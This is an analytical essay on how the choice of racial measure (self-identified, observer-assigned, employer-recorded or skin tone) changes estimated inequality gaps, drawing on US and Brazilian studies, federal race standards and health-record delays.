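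Saperstein and Penner argued that social position drives some of the changes in people's recorded race. People who lost their jobs were more likely to be classified as Black later, both by interviewers and by themselves, while people who married were more likely to be classified as White. Incarceration and poverty also predicted changes. If they are right, racial inequality partly sustains itself, because some successful people are reclassified as White and some unsuccessful people stop being classified as White.

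Kramer, DeFina and Hannon replied in 2016 that recording errors could produce the same pattern. They copied respondents' self-identified race in 2002 back to 1979, so that nobody's race changed between the two years, and then altered 1.6 per cent of the 1979 entries at random. Unemployment and poverty still appeared to predict a change of race.

In *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error*, Gullickson uses an invented population of 10,000 to explain why random errors would do this. Gullickson is a friend of Saperstein and Penner and has written with Saperstein on the subject. In the example, 9,000 people belong to an advantaged group with 10 per cent unemployment, and 1,000 belong to a disadvantaged group with 20 per cent. Nobody changes group, but the records put 1 per cent of people in the wrong group in each of two years.

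Of the people who seem to leave the disadvantaged group, about 90 are advantaged people whom the first record misclassified, and about 10 are disadvantaged people whom the second record misclassified. Because most were advantaged all along, their unemployment rate is about 11 per cent, well below the 20 per cent among people who stay in the disadvantaged group. It therefore looks as if having a job helped them to leave. The false effect disappears in a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with themselves at other times.

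Saperstein and Penner (2016), in *Still Searching for a True Race?*, replied that their critics had put errors into only one of the two race measures. When they divided the errors between both, the simulated effects shrank. For self-identification as Black, the real association with unemployment was 0.76 on a log-odds scale, where zero means no association, while errors alone produced an average of 0.37. Results were also similar after they removed "blips", single odd classifications with two matching ones on either side.

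The same simulation gives them less support on observed race. The association between unemployment and classification as Black by interviewers was 0.32 in the real data and 0.33 with random errors alone. For classification as White, the figures were −0.29 and −0.26. The simulation treats every change as an error, so it shows only that errors could account for most of the association. Random errors alone also fit badly with the finding that 30 per cent of the people whose classification changed had five or more discrepant classifications.

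Many of those people were probably Hispanic. In the 2016 reply, 87 per cent of respondents who reported a Hispanic origin had at least one discrepant classification, compared with 8 per cent of everyone else. The critics attributed these discrepancies to a form that made interviewers choose between Black, White and other. Gullickson objects that this is not a recording error, because an interviewer who hesitates between "White" and "other" may still be swayed by the person's status. The objection is fair, but it makes the fixed-effects results more important, because they can separate a change in status from lasting differences between people.

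Those results are weak for observed race. In Saperstein and Penner's fixed-effects models, the estimated effect of unemployment on being classified as White by interviewers fell by more than 90 per cent, and that of incarceration by about 80 per cent. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero, though unemployment still slightly raised the chance of being classified as Black. The estimates for self-identification held up somewhat better, but they compare 1979 with 2002, and the survey asked about race differently in those two years. Saperstein and Penner reply that their models have little power to detect small effects and that 28 of 32 estimates for unemployment were in the predicted direction.

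Hannon and DeFina (2016), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, examined 620 respondents who had been in jail or prison. Interviewers classified 61 of them as White less often during incarceration than before it, and another 61 more often. In a response published with that study, Saperstein and Penner pointed to a younger national sample, in which men who reported an arrest were more likely to be classified as Black afterwards, even in fixed-effects models. Their case that status affects observed race now depends more on that finding and the clothing experiments than on the survey that started the dispute.

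## How does the choice of measure change the size of a measured gap?

As the hiring example showed, regrouping people by observed instead of self-identified race can widen or narrow a measured gap. It can also leave the gap unchanged, or create one where there was none.

Suppose a system screens 1,000 people and flags some of them for investigation. Of the 1,000, 200 identify as members of a minority, 200 look like members to observers, and 160 are in both groups.

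| | Observers see as members | Observers see as non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify as members | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Do not identify as members | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The system flags 30 per cent of the people whom observers see as members of the group and 20 per cent of everyone else, so the gap by observed race is 10 percentage points. An auditor who knows only how people identify finds a gap of 7.5 points. Among the 200 people who identify as members, the system flags 48 of the 160 whom observers also see as members and 8 of the other 40, a total of 56, or 28 per cent. Among the 800 who do not, it flags 12 of the 40 whom observers see as members and 152 of the other 760, a total of 164, or 20.5 per cent.

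Each of these rates consists of the basic 20 per cent plus 10 extra points for the share of the group whom observers see as members. That share is 80 per cent among people who identify as members and 5 per cent among people who do not. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the basic 20 per cent and leaves 10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5. With S for self-identified membership and O for observed membership, the general misclassification rule is:

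gap by S = gap by O × [P(O = 1 | S = 1) − P(O = 1 | S = 0)]

The bracket equals 1 if the two measures agree about everyone and 0 if they are unrelated. So self-identification understates the gap when only observed race affects the outcome. The result reverses if the outcome depends on self-identification, for instance because the system uses the race people select on a form. The gap is then 10 points when measured by self-identification and 7.5 when measured by observed race.

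The two reductions match only because both groups have 200 members. If observers instead saw just 100 people as members, 90 of whom identified that way, a 10-point gap by observed race would shrink to 4.4 points by self-identification. A 10-point gap by self-identification would shrink to 7.8 points by observed race.

Observed race and self-identification may also both affect the outcome. In the original group of 1,000, suppose that looking like a member adds 8 points to the chance of a flag and identifying as one adds 4. The gap is then 11 points by observed race and 10 by self-identification. Observed race has twice the effect, but the two gaps are so similar that an auditor might conclude that the choice of measure makes no difference.

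### A gap from nothing

The rule assumes that people whom observers classify the same way are equally likely to be flagged, whether or not they identify as members of the group. It fails if the outcome, or something closely related to it, influences how observers classify people.

Suppose the system flags 20 per cent of each group by self-identification, or 40 of the 200 members and 160 of the 800 others. Observers then mistake 20 flagged non-members for members and 20 unflagged members for non-members. The observed group still has 200 people, but 60 of them, or 30 per cent, are flagged. Among the other 800, 140 are flagged, or 17.5 per cent. Misclassifying 40 of the 1,000 people has produced a gap of 12.5 percentage points, although the system flagged both self-identified groups at the same rate. The opposite mistakes could hide a real gap of the same size.

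A second formula covers this case as well as the first one. When m people move in each direction between a group of n₁ members and a group of n₀ others, the gap changes by:

m × (rate among people who move in − rate among people who move out) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

In the first example, switching from self-identification to observed race moves 40 people each way. The rates of those moving in and those moving out differ by 10 points, so the gap grows by 40 × 10 × (1/200 + 1/800) = 2.5 points. In the second example, 20 people move each way and their rates differ by 100 points, so the same formula gives 12.5 points. If the people moving in and out have the same rate, the gap stays the same however many people move. The formula makes no assumption about what caused the outcome, so an auditor cannot use it to determine which of two gaps better reflects how the system treats people.

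### Two Brazilian surveys with opposite results

Much of the evidence on this question comes from Brazil, because its racial categories overlap more than American ones and its surveys have often recorded race in several ways. In *Does it Matter Who Answers the Race Question?*, Telles and Lim (1998) used a 1995 survey of urban Brazilians. Interviewers noted each person's race before asking any questions, then asked people to choose a category themselves. The analysis covered 4,000 people who gave their income and whom both the interviewer and the respondent placed in one of three categories, White, Black or brown. "Brown" is the usual translation of *pardo*, a census category for people of mixed appearance or ancestry.

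Telles and Lim compared people of similar age, sex and schooling, and adjusted for region and city size. White people earned 17 per cent more than brown people by self-classification, but 26 per cent more by the interviewers' classification. The gap between Black and brown people was nearly the same by both measures, at 12 and 13 per cent. The table shows why the gap between white and brown people was larger by the interviewers' classification.

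| Own classification | Interviewer's classification | People | Income compared with people classified as brown by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 1,981 | 25% higher |
| Brown | White | 248 | 26% higher |
| White | Brown | 247 | 4% higher |
| Brown | Brown | 872 | (comparison group) |

Almost equal numbers of people changed category in each direction, but their incomes were very different. People who classified themselves as brown but whom interviewers saw as White earned about as much as other White people, while those who classified themselves as White but whom interviewers saw as brown earned little more than other brown people. Self-classification therefore made the gap smaller by putting the higher earners in the brown group and the lower earners in the White group.

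Telles and Lim argued that interviewers' classifications were the better measure for studying discrimination, because employers also act on the race they see. Their results fit that view, but they could also arise if interviewers took better-off people to be White. The interviewers did not yet know a person's income, but could see clothing and other signs of status. Telles and Lim thought the evidence supported the Brazilian saying that "money whitens". *Racial ambiguity among the Brazilian population*, Telles's separate analysis of a 1995 national survey, found that interviewers tended to whiten more highly educated people. Comparing people with similar schooling partly addresses this problem, but they can still differ in wealth. Part of the 26 per cent gap may therefore come from how interviewers classified better-off people rather than from discrimination.

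Bailey, Loveman and Muniz (2012), in *Measures of “Race” and the Analysis of Racial Inequality in Brazil*, also found larger earnings gaps when interviewers defined race. They used a national sample with race measured in six formats, and Brazil's population could be mostly White or mostly Black depending on the format. The gaps were widest among high earners, so a comparison of averages would miss some of the inequality.

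A gap can also barely change when many people are reclassified. Muniz and Bailey (2022), in *Does race response shift impact racial inequality?*, followed 400,046 people in Brazil's six largest metropolitan areas who took part in an employment survey between 2002 and 2012. When the survey asked about race again after nine months, 16 per cent of people had moved between White and non-White. White people's average hourly earnings were 1.77 times those of non-White people by the first set of answers and 1.78 times by the second.

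About 8 per cent of the sample changed from non-White to White, and about 8 per cent changed the other way. Based on Muniz and Bailey's totals, the first group earned an average of 7.80 reais an hour and the second 7.65. The term in the formula for the difference between people moving in and out was therefore close to zero, whereas it was large in Telles and Lim's survey.

Muniz and Bailey conclude that changed answers have little effect on estimates of racial inequality. When they simulated people moving only from White to non-White, the ratio rose only to 1.82. However, the same totals give a ratio of about 1.96 among people who gave the same answer both times. People who changed their answers narrowed the gap by a similar amount in both rounds, so comparing the rounds does not reveal their effect. The higher ratio is not necessarily the true one, because consistent answers were most common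 among the richest White people and the poorest non-White people.

The survey also repeated one question instead of comparing two dimensions of race. One household member usually answered for everyone, so some of the changes may only reflect a different person answering. Muniz and Bailey's result shows that a high rate of disagreement can leave a gap unchanged, but it doesn't show that self-identified and observed race would give the same gap.

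### Three measures for the same workers

The most detailed comparison also comes from Brazil. Employers there must report the race of every worker in a formal job, and most seem to do so without asking the worker. Candidates for public office declare their own race and supply a standard photograph. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* (Sant'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer, 2026) links these records for about 330,000 people who ran for office between 2014 and 2024 and had private-sector jobs between 2003 and 2015. Most ran for part-time seats on local councils, and about 85 per cent of candidates lose. Software located the skin in each photograph and calculated its average colour. The linked records therefore include each person's observed race, self-identified race and skin colour, which is one aspect of phenotype. The study combines brown and Black workers into one non-White group.

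The employer's entry for race differed from the worker's own declaration in 28 per cent of the yearly records. Employers listed 40 per cent of self-declared non-White workers as White, and 18 per cent of self-declared White workers as non-White. Gender differed in only 2 per cent of records, which again suggests that carelessness alone does not explain the differences in race.

Education affected how employers classified people. Among workers with the same skin tone, employers were about 10 percentage points less likely to list those who had been to university as non-White than those who had not reached high school. This could be partly because educated people work for firms that list more of their staff as White. But the difference was still about 3 points between workers in the same firm and occupation, and 1.4 points when they had also declared the same race. Workers who had earned more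 in a previous job were also more likely to be classified as White.

The table shows how much less non-White workers earned by each measure. The skin-tone row gives the difference in pay for skin one standard deviation darker. If skin tone followed a bell curve, someone one standard deviation darker than average would be darker than about five in six people.

| Measure | No controls except year (%) | Same age, gender and education (%) | Also same region (%) | Same age, gender, education, firm and occupation (%) |
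|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's classification | 14.8 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Self-declared race | 16.3 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Skin tone, per standard deviation | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

The skin-tone figures are smaller partly because they are for a one-unit difference in skin tone, not for the difference between White and non-White workers. The 2.6 per cent therefore does not mean that appearance matters little.

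The gaps in the first two rows are similar, but neither measure could account for the other's gap. Under the misclassification rule, if pay depended only on the employer's classification, the rates of disagreement imply that the gap by self-declared race would be about 6 per cent instead of 16.3. If pay depended only on self-declared race, the gap by the employer's classification would be about 7 per cent instead of 14.8. Each measure must therefore be related to pay in some way that the other does not capture. For self-declared race, this might include family background or where a person grew up. When Sant’Anna and colleagues included both measures for workers in the same firm and occupation, an employer's classification as non-White was associated with 1.7 per cent lower pay, and declaring oneself non-White with 1.5 per cent.

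The gap by self-declared race is larger in the first three columns, contrary to what Telles and Lim, and Bailey and colleagues, found. Observed race therefore does not always give the larger gap, even within one country. Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. The people who enter race in company records may judge it differently from interviewers, the workers were all political candidates, and the later study compared White people with brown and Black people together. More Brazilians had also begun to identify as Black or brown by then.

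### How controls can remove what a study is looking for

The gap measured by the employer's classification of race falls by 86 per cent from the first column to the last. Researchers often attribute such a fall to differences in skills and jobs. Sant’Anna and colleagues argue that this overstates the role of skills when those characteristics also influence how an employer classifies a worker's race.

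Suppose an employer assumes that all graduates are White and everyone else is non-White, and pays workers less if it believes they are non-White. A researcher who compares workers with the same education will find almost no differences in perceived race among them. Clerical errors may create a few exceptions, but the employer still pays those workers according to its real opinion of their race. The researcher would find no racial gap, even though the employer's idea of race lowered people's pay.

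Real employers also judge race by skin tone and other features, so controls remove only part of the difference in perceived race. In the Brazilian data, skin one standard deviation darker raised the chance of a non-White classification by 11 percentage points overall, but by 6.8 points among workers of similar age, gender and education in the same firm and occupation. Leaving out education would not solve the problem, because education also affects pay for other reasons. When controls shrink the pay gap, researchers cannot tell from the size of the fall alone how much came from real differences in skills and how much from removing differences in perceived race.

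Sant’Anna and colleagues therefore propose the perception-normalised disparity, which runs the misclassification rule backwards:

perception-normalised disparity = difference in pay by skin tone ÷ difference in the chance of a non-White classification by skin tone

Workers with skin one standard deviation darker earn 2.6 per cent less, and employers are 11 percentage points more likely to list them as non-White. If darker skin lowers pay only by changing the race an employer sees, the 11 extra people in every 100 whom employers see as non-White must account for the whole difference. Each would have to earn about 23.5 per cent less (2.6 ÷ 0.11). The equivalent figure for workers of similar age, gender and education in the same firm and occupation is 8.0 per cent, about four times the 2.1 per cent in the table.

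Reading these figures as the effect of perceived race requires two strong assumptions. First, skin tone must affect pay only through whether a person is classified as White or non-White, which would be false if employers or customers favoured lighter-skinned people within each category. Second, after controls, darker-skinned workers must not differ from lighter-skinned workers in other ways that affect pay, such as school quality. Even if both assumptions hold, the figure applies only to people whose classification depends on their skin tone, and a version based on names could give a different result. Sant’Anna and colleagues present the measure mainly as a way of scaling gaps and do not claim to have isolated the effect of discrimination.

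The same division can be done with self-declared race. People whose skin was one standard deviation darker were 15.4 percentage points more likely to declare themselves non-White, and dividing by this figure gives a disparity of 16.8 per cent. The division therefore cannot show which kind of race affects pay. The comparison within firms and occupations gives more support to the employer's view, because the estimate stayed at about 8 per cent when Sant’Anna and colleagues added self-declared race, but that support still depends on the other assumptions.

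The scaling is more convincing as a remedy for noisy data. Lighting can make the same person look darker in one photograph than in another, which weakens any measured relationship with skin tone. Among people with several photographs, the researchers used half of each person's pictures to correct for noise in the other half. The pay difference per standard deviation rose from 5.1 to 11.4 per cent, and the effect on employers' classifications rose from 15.2 to 34.6 points. Because both rose by a similar proportion, dividing the pay difference by the effect on classifications gave about 33 per cent before and after the correction.

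The choice of measure can also change comparisons between places. Differences in pay by skin tone were similar in Brazil's North and Southeast. But skin tone influenced employers' classifications more than twice as much in the Southeast, so the scaled gap was smaller there. An analyst with only photographs and wages would have concluded that the two regions were alike.

### Does better prediction mean a better measure?

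Telles and Lim gave a second reason for preferring interviewers' classifications, which was that they explained income better than people's own answers did. This suggests a simple way to choose a measure: try them all and keep the one that predicts the outcome best. Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026), in *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, tried this with the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, the American survey at the centre of the dispute over unemployment and reclassification. It has four measures of race:

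- a variable from a 1978 screening interview, with the categories Black, Hispanic and neither, which drew on observation, the father's race, surname and the language spoken at home
- the origins people reported in 1979, when they could choose up to six
- the race and Hispanic origin people reported in 2002, in census categories
- the race that interviewers recorded in 17 rounds between 1979 and 1998.

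Researchers who use these measures must also decide whether to treat Hispanic as a race, where to put multiracial people and which small groups to merge. Different decisions produced 29 specifications, which Williams-Baron and Saperstein tested on hourly wages, annual salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline, separately for women and men, for a total of ten comparisons.

They ranked the models with two statistics, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

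AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the probability of the data under the model, k is the number of quantities the model estimates, and n is the number of people. Lower scores are better, and researchers usually treat a difference of ten points as very strong evidence. Both statistics penalise extra categories, but with several thousand people the BIC penalty is about four times as large.

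No measure was best overall. By AIC, some version of self-identification was best in all ten comparisons, usually the detailed origins from 1979. By BIC, interviewers' observations, which need fewer categories, were more often best. For depression, the best measure by AIC was self-identification from 1979 for women and from 2002 for men. Unemployment was the only outcome for which the same specification was best for both sexes on both statistics.

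The 1978 screening variable was always 11 to 71 points worse than the best measure. Yet it is the survey's default, and many researchers label everyone in its "neither" category as White. The choice of measure also changed the predicted unemployment rate for Black men, which was 6.5 per cent with the 2002 answers, but about 4.8 per cent with the screening variable and 4.9 per cent with the 1979 answers. The 1979 and 2002 answers are both self-identified, so a gap can depend on when and how a survey asks about race, even if the dimension of race stays the same.

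By contrast, *So What "Should" We Use?* (Howell and Emerson, 2017) found that the five-category "pentagon" of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American clearly performed best. The alternatives were the census races, the census races plus Hispanic, a division into White, "honorary White" and "collective Black", and a rating of skin tone. Skin tone explained the least inequality, according to Contexts' *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality*. Accounts of the study agree that two of its three outcomes were income and health, but differ on whether the third was education or housing.

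Howell and Emerson's result is a good reason to use the pentagon when describing American inequality with a single variable, but it cannot rule out discrimination by skin tone. Contexts therefore went too far in taking it to suggest that inequality depends on membership of a racial group and not on appearance. A skin-tone scale can give the same value to a Hispanic and an Asian person whose circumstances are very different, so it will predict poorly across a whole population even if skin tone matters a great deal within each group. Ratings may also contain more noise than answers about racial category, and the Brazilian photographs show how much such noise can hide.

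A measure of race can also predict an outcome well because the outcome, or something related to it, influenced how people were classified. If census enumerators wrote "White" for everyone with a degree, their race column would predict income very well, because it would really be a record of education. In the "gap from nothing" example, observed race predicts who has a flag and self-identification does not, but only because the flags influenced observed race. A researcher who finds that interviewers' classifications predict income best must therefore ask whether income influenced those classifications.

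Williams-Baron and Saperstein also reject prediction as the main test. They advise researchers to start with the process that might produce the inequality, choose a type of measure that suits it, and only then compare how well different versions of that measure fit. This is sensible, although researchers can still disagree when several processes are plausible.

In such cases, using two measures together may help. Adding the best version of observed race to the best version of self-identification improved AIC in all ten comparisons, by 5 to 31 points in eight and by one or two points for men's depression and school discipline. This suggests each measure usually contains information the other lacks. The evidence from BIC is weaker. Williams-Baron and Saperstein report improvements in three comparisons, but for two, men's unemployment and men's depression, their table gives identical values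 for AIC and BIC, which is impossible with thousands of people. Recalculating BIC from the formula leaves an improvement for unemployment but not for depression.

Adding a second measure of race changed estimates of school discipline. When the model included only the origins women reported in 1979, it predicted that 29.2 per cent of Black women had ever been suspended or expelled. Adding observed race lowered the estimate for identifying as Black to 21.9 per cent and gave a separate estimate of 25.4 per cent for women whom interviewers always saw as Black. Williams-Baron and Saperstein suggest that teachers' perceptions of race affected whom schools punished. That is plausible, but the interviewers were not the teachers, and they made most of their observations after 1980, when the record of school discipline ended. Some fall in the first estimate was also likely regardless of teachers' perceptions,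 because two closely related variables tend to share an association between them.

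## What do people's own answers about race measure?

American official statistics treat a person's own answer as the best record of their race, partly out of respect. When the US government revised its racial categories in 1997, the committee in charge included respect for individual dignity among its principles and wanted people to identify themselves wherever possible (Federal Register, 1997). An official who overrules someone's answer tells them who they are, and may also lose information. For example, Feliciano's observers usually saw people who identified with two races as belonging to only one.

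Self-identification also makes figures comparable. To find out whether a hospital reaches the Native American residents of its city, an analyst divides the number of Native American patients by the number of Native American residents. The count of residents comes from census answers, so the count of patients should come from a similar question. Death certificates often differ from the census on who is American Indian or Alaska Native, so the recorded death rates for these groups are too low.

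The federal race categories apply to civil rights reports as well as to statistics. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which collects workforce figures from large employers, prefers employees' own answers about race, but an employer can use records or observation when someone declines to answer.

Some outcomes also depend on what people believe about themselves. People act on their own sense of who they are when they decide how to vote or which church to join, whatever a stranger would have guessed. Self-identification is also useful for population health, though less obviously, because illness also depends on how others have treated a person. Health departments need to know which communities are ill and how to reach them, and shared identity helps hold communities together. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026)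 warns that officials would be less able to improve people's health without such data. In Howell and Emerson's comparison, self-identified categories also explained more of the variation in health than skin tone did.

The case for using self-identification is weaker in studies of how other people treat someone. The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), the current federal standard, summarises public comments on this point. Some commenters argued that observed race measures something different from self-identification, rather than the same thing less well, and is suited to studying discrimination.

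### Open answers and boxes

People often describe themselves differently when they can use their own words. Brazil's census has never offered *moreno*, a flexible word for brown colouring, or *negro*, the word that Black political movements prefer. In a 1976 national survey there, a third of people who answered an open question called themselves *moreno*, and fewer than 1 per cent chose *negro*.

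Two later surveys of urban Brazilians, in 1995 and 2008, included both an open question and the census list. The share who called themselves *negro* in answer to the open question rose from 3 to almost 8 per cent, and the share who picked "White" from the list fell by almost 13 percentage points. Between the surveys, universities began introducing racial quotas and a new law required schools to teach Afro-Brazilian history, so politics probably explains part of the change. The census list could capture only some of the change, because a person who had started to call themselves *negro* still had to tick "Black" or "brown", and may have ticked the same box before.

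Tick boxes on American forms can also hide part of an answer. While preparing the 2024 standard, federal researchers interviewed people who had described themselves as both Latino and Black when they were recruited. When shown a single question that listed both options, about half ticked only "Hispanic or Latino". An analyst who saw only the form would group them with Latinos who have never thought of themselves as Black. An open question avoids this, but someone must then sort thousands of replies into groups, and may sort them in ways the respondents would reject.

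### The federal categories

The race categories on most American forms follow Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in 1977 and has revised twice. The table combines the directive's 2024 text with the history in the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026).

| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
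| Racial categories | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White | Asian and Pacific Islander become separate categories | Middle Eastern or North African becomes a separate category |
| Hispanic origin | An ethnicity, separate from race | An ethnicity, separate from race | One of seven equal options in a combined question |
| People of mixed background | The one category closest to how their community recognises them | As many categories as they choose | As many categories as they choose |

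The 1977 rule classified people of mixed background by how their community saw them, so it was closer to observed race than to self-identification. The 1997 version made self-identification the preferred method unless observation was more practical. Records from 1985 and 2005 can therefore measure different things under similar headings.

The combined question addresses a problem with how Hispanic people answer a separate race question. In the 2020 census, 43.5 per cent of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were counted only as "Some Other Race". Under the 2024 standard, they can tick "Hispanic or Latino" alone. When the Census Bureau tested this format in 2015 on a sample of 1.2 million homes, far fewer Hispanic people chose the "other" option. Critics feared that the change would reduce the count of Black Latinos. The trial found no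 significant difference in that count, but the later interviews suggest that the critics had reason to worry.

Earlier standards defined people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. An audit that uses the 1997 categories therefore adds an Iranian American's results to the White average, where poor treatment of a small group is easy to miss. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives estimates of the group's size in 2024 that range from 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on how one counts ancestry, race and language. In the 2015 trial, most people who identified as Armenian, Somali or Sudanese did not choose the new category.

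When people can't report their own race, the 2024 standard allows someone who knows them to answer, an agency to copy an existing record, or an observer to judge their race. Agencies that publish survey statistics must tell users which method they used.

The 2024 standard is still formally in force in December 2026, but its future is doubtful. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the standard applied but postponed the deadlines, and DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended* gives the final compliance date as 28 September 2029. In December 2025, an official confirmed that the government was reviewing the changes (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). The Office of Management and Budget (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans.

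The Census Bureau had planned to use the combined question in its 2027 American Community Survey, the source of the Folktables data. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that the bureau went back to the 1997 version in May 2026. Researchers may soon have to compare federal datasets from the same year in which "White" covers different people.

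The 2030 census may not ask about race. In a proposed rule published in September, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the Census Bureau argues that a count for dividing up seats in Congress should be colour-blind. Some conservatives go further and object to official racial categories as a basis for sorting citizens. Civil rights groups reply that dropping the question would give the government more power to decide people's race for them. According to Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, the Bureau could still ask about race in other surveys and get the data from government records, but it has not said whether records would replace people's answers in the census. If they did, the census would move away from direct self-identification for the first time since adopting it, though some of those records began as people's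 own answers. The campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted 149,928 public comments submitted before the 2 November deadline. The Bureau must give Congress its list of census topics by April 2027.

### Answers that change, go missing or arrive late

Small changes to a form can alter people's answers. In one test for the 2024 standard, officials added a note saying that people could report more than one group, and noticeably fewer people reported more than one. The way answers are processed also affects the results. The share of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 2.9 per cent in 2010 to 10.2 per cent in 2020, and the Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the increase to better question design and coding. People may also answer the same question differently after events such as losing a job, although how often this happens is disputed.

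Many records contain no answer when an analyst needs one. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) examined records from more than 1,000 American primary care practices, covering 5.3 million adults whose race eventually appeared in the data. They measured the time between the first date each patient's race could have appeared and the date it did. There was some delay for 73 per cent, and for more than half it was at least 60 days. Patients may have hesitated to answer, staff may not have asked, or the practice may have been slow to send its data. The study cannot separate these causes.

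The delays matter more because they did not affect patients at random. Patients with delays were older, visited more often and had more health problems. They were also more likely to be White and less likely to be Hispanic.

Gosciak and colleagues then asked what an analyst would have concluded from the data available at the time. They took 1.8 million patients from the first three months of 2018 and kept the health results fixed, so only the number of patients with a known race changed. At the end of the quarter, 59 per cent of them had a recorded race. The table shows how far the early figures fell below the final ones. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, show how much the gaps between groups changed.

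| Share of patients with | White (points too low) | Black (points too low) | Native American (points too low) | Change in White–Black gap | Change in White–Native gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blood sugar test | 5.34 | 5.26 | 4.14 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| An electrocardiogram | 4.85 | 4.53 | 1.07 | 0.32 | 3.78 |
| A diagnosis of high blood pressure | 1.88 | 2.09 | 1.64 | −0.21 | 0.24 |

If two groups' rates are too high or too low by the same amount, the gap between them is still correct. The early figures for blood sugar tests were more than five points too low for both White and Black patients, so the gap between them was almost right. The figures for electrocardiograms were wrong by very different amounts for White and Native American patients, so the gap between them was off by nearly four points.

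Errors can be larger in individual states and practices than in national averages. Early data from Arkansas showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but three years later, the data for the same quarter showed a gap of more than five points. In individual practices, 13 per cent of the early estimates were wrong by more than ten points. An auditor who checks a medical system every three months could therefore miss a disparity or report one that later disappears.

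The final figures are only partly reliable as ground truth. The study left out about 900,000 patients whose race was never recorded in a usable form, and these patients may differ from those who answered late. Some entries may also have come from staff rather than patients.

### Brazil's verification panels

People have a reason to change their answer when a racial category gives access to a university place or a job. Brazil has dealt with this problem since Rio de Janeiro introduced racial quotas at its state universities in 2001. A 2012 law extended quotas to all federal universities. It reserves half of the places for pupils from state schools and, within that half, a share for Black, brown and Indigenous applicants that matches their share of the state's population. A 2014 law reserved 20 per cent of federal civil service posts for Black and brown candidates. Its replacement in 2025 raised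 the share to 30 per cent and added Indigenous people and *quilombolas*, members of communities descended from people who escaped slavery.

In Brazil, applicants first declare their race using the census categories, and a panel then decides whether to confirm the declaration. This procedure is called heteroidentification, and the 2018 rules for the federal civil service set out its usual form. Five people of different genders and colours meet the candidate and film the session. They consider only physical features, such as skin colour, hair and face shape, and ignore old documents and ancestry. The panel decides by majority, and a rejected candidate can appeal to a different panel of three. If the panel has a reasonable doubt about the candidate's appearance, the candidate's declaration stands.

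Brazil's Supreme Court accepted such checks in 2017, provided that panels respect candidates' dignity and their right to defend themselves. The 2025 law makes a confirmation procedure part of civil service recruitment. The 2012 university law mentions only self-declaration, but universities set up their own panels after complaints of fraud.

Supporters of the panels argue that the check should match the purpose of the quota. In the 1950s the sociologist Oracy Nogueira distinguished prejudice based on appearance from prejudice based on ancestry. He thought the first was typical of Brazil and the second of the United States. If he was right, a person who looks White but has a Black grandmother has avoided much of the discrimination that quotas are meant to offset, and observed race would be a better test of eligibility than self-identified race. Panels may also discourage false declarations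 from people who know that somebody will look at them.

Opponents reply that judgments of appearance are too uncertain to decide someone's career, especially for people in the broad "brown" category. In 2007 the University of Brasília, which then judged candidates from photographs, accepted one identical twin for its quota and rejected the other. It later replaced the photographs with interviews. Interviews give a panel more information, but some of it concerns social status. Sant'Anna and colleagues found that employers were less likely to list university-educated workers as non-White than other workers with the same skin tone, and a panel could make a similar mistake.

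Even a fairly accurate panel can reject many honest applicants if few people lie. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 quota applicants make false declarations, and that a panel catches 40 of them but wrongly rejects 4 per cent of the other 950. It rejects 78 people, and almost half of them (38) are eligible. This is a good reason to let the applicant's declaration stand in doubtful cases, though doing so lets more false declarations through.

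Brazil's university quotas also mix two measures of race. The number of reserved places depends on the census, which records what households report, while panels decide by appearance who can have them. If panels use a narrower idea of "brown" than the public does, there will be many places relative to the number of people who qualify. Mixing the measures is defensible if the aim is to compensate for treatment based on looks, but it means an auditor has to know whether a university's race column holds every applicant's declaration or only those a panel confirmed. The people included in the first but not the second are mostly those whose identity and appearance do not match.

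### What people think others see

Surveys can also ask people how others see them. Jones and colleagues (2008) used a question from a 2004 US government health survey, "How do other people usually classify you in this country?" Eight states had asked it alongside the usual question about a person's own race, so the researchers could compare people who identified in the same way but thought others saw them differently. The health differences in the table are adjusted for age, education and language.

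| People who identified as | Said others usually saw them as White (%) | Comparison group | Extra share of those seen as White in excellent or very good health (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 26.8 | Hispanic people seen as Hispanic | 8.7 |
| American Indian | 47.6 | American Indians seen as American Indian | 15.4 |
| More than one race | 59.5 | Multiracial people seen as Black | 23.6 |

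A dataset with only self-identified race would have hidden these differences inside each group. People who thought others saw them as White reported similar health whether or not they identified as White. *An empirical analysis of White privilege* (Kwate, 2014) describes the two groups' health as essentially the same, which is a little too strong because some of the groups were small and the study could have missed a modest difference.

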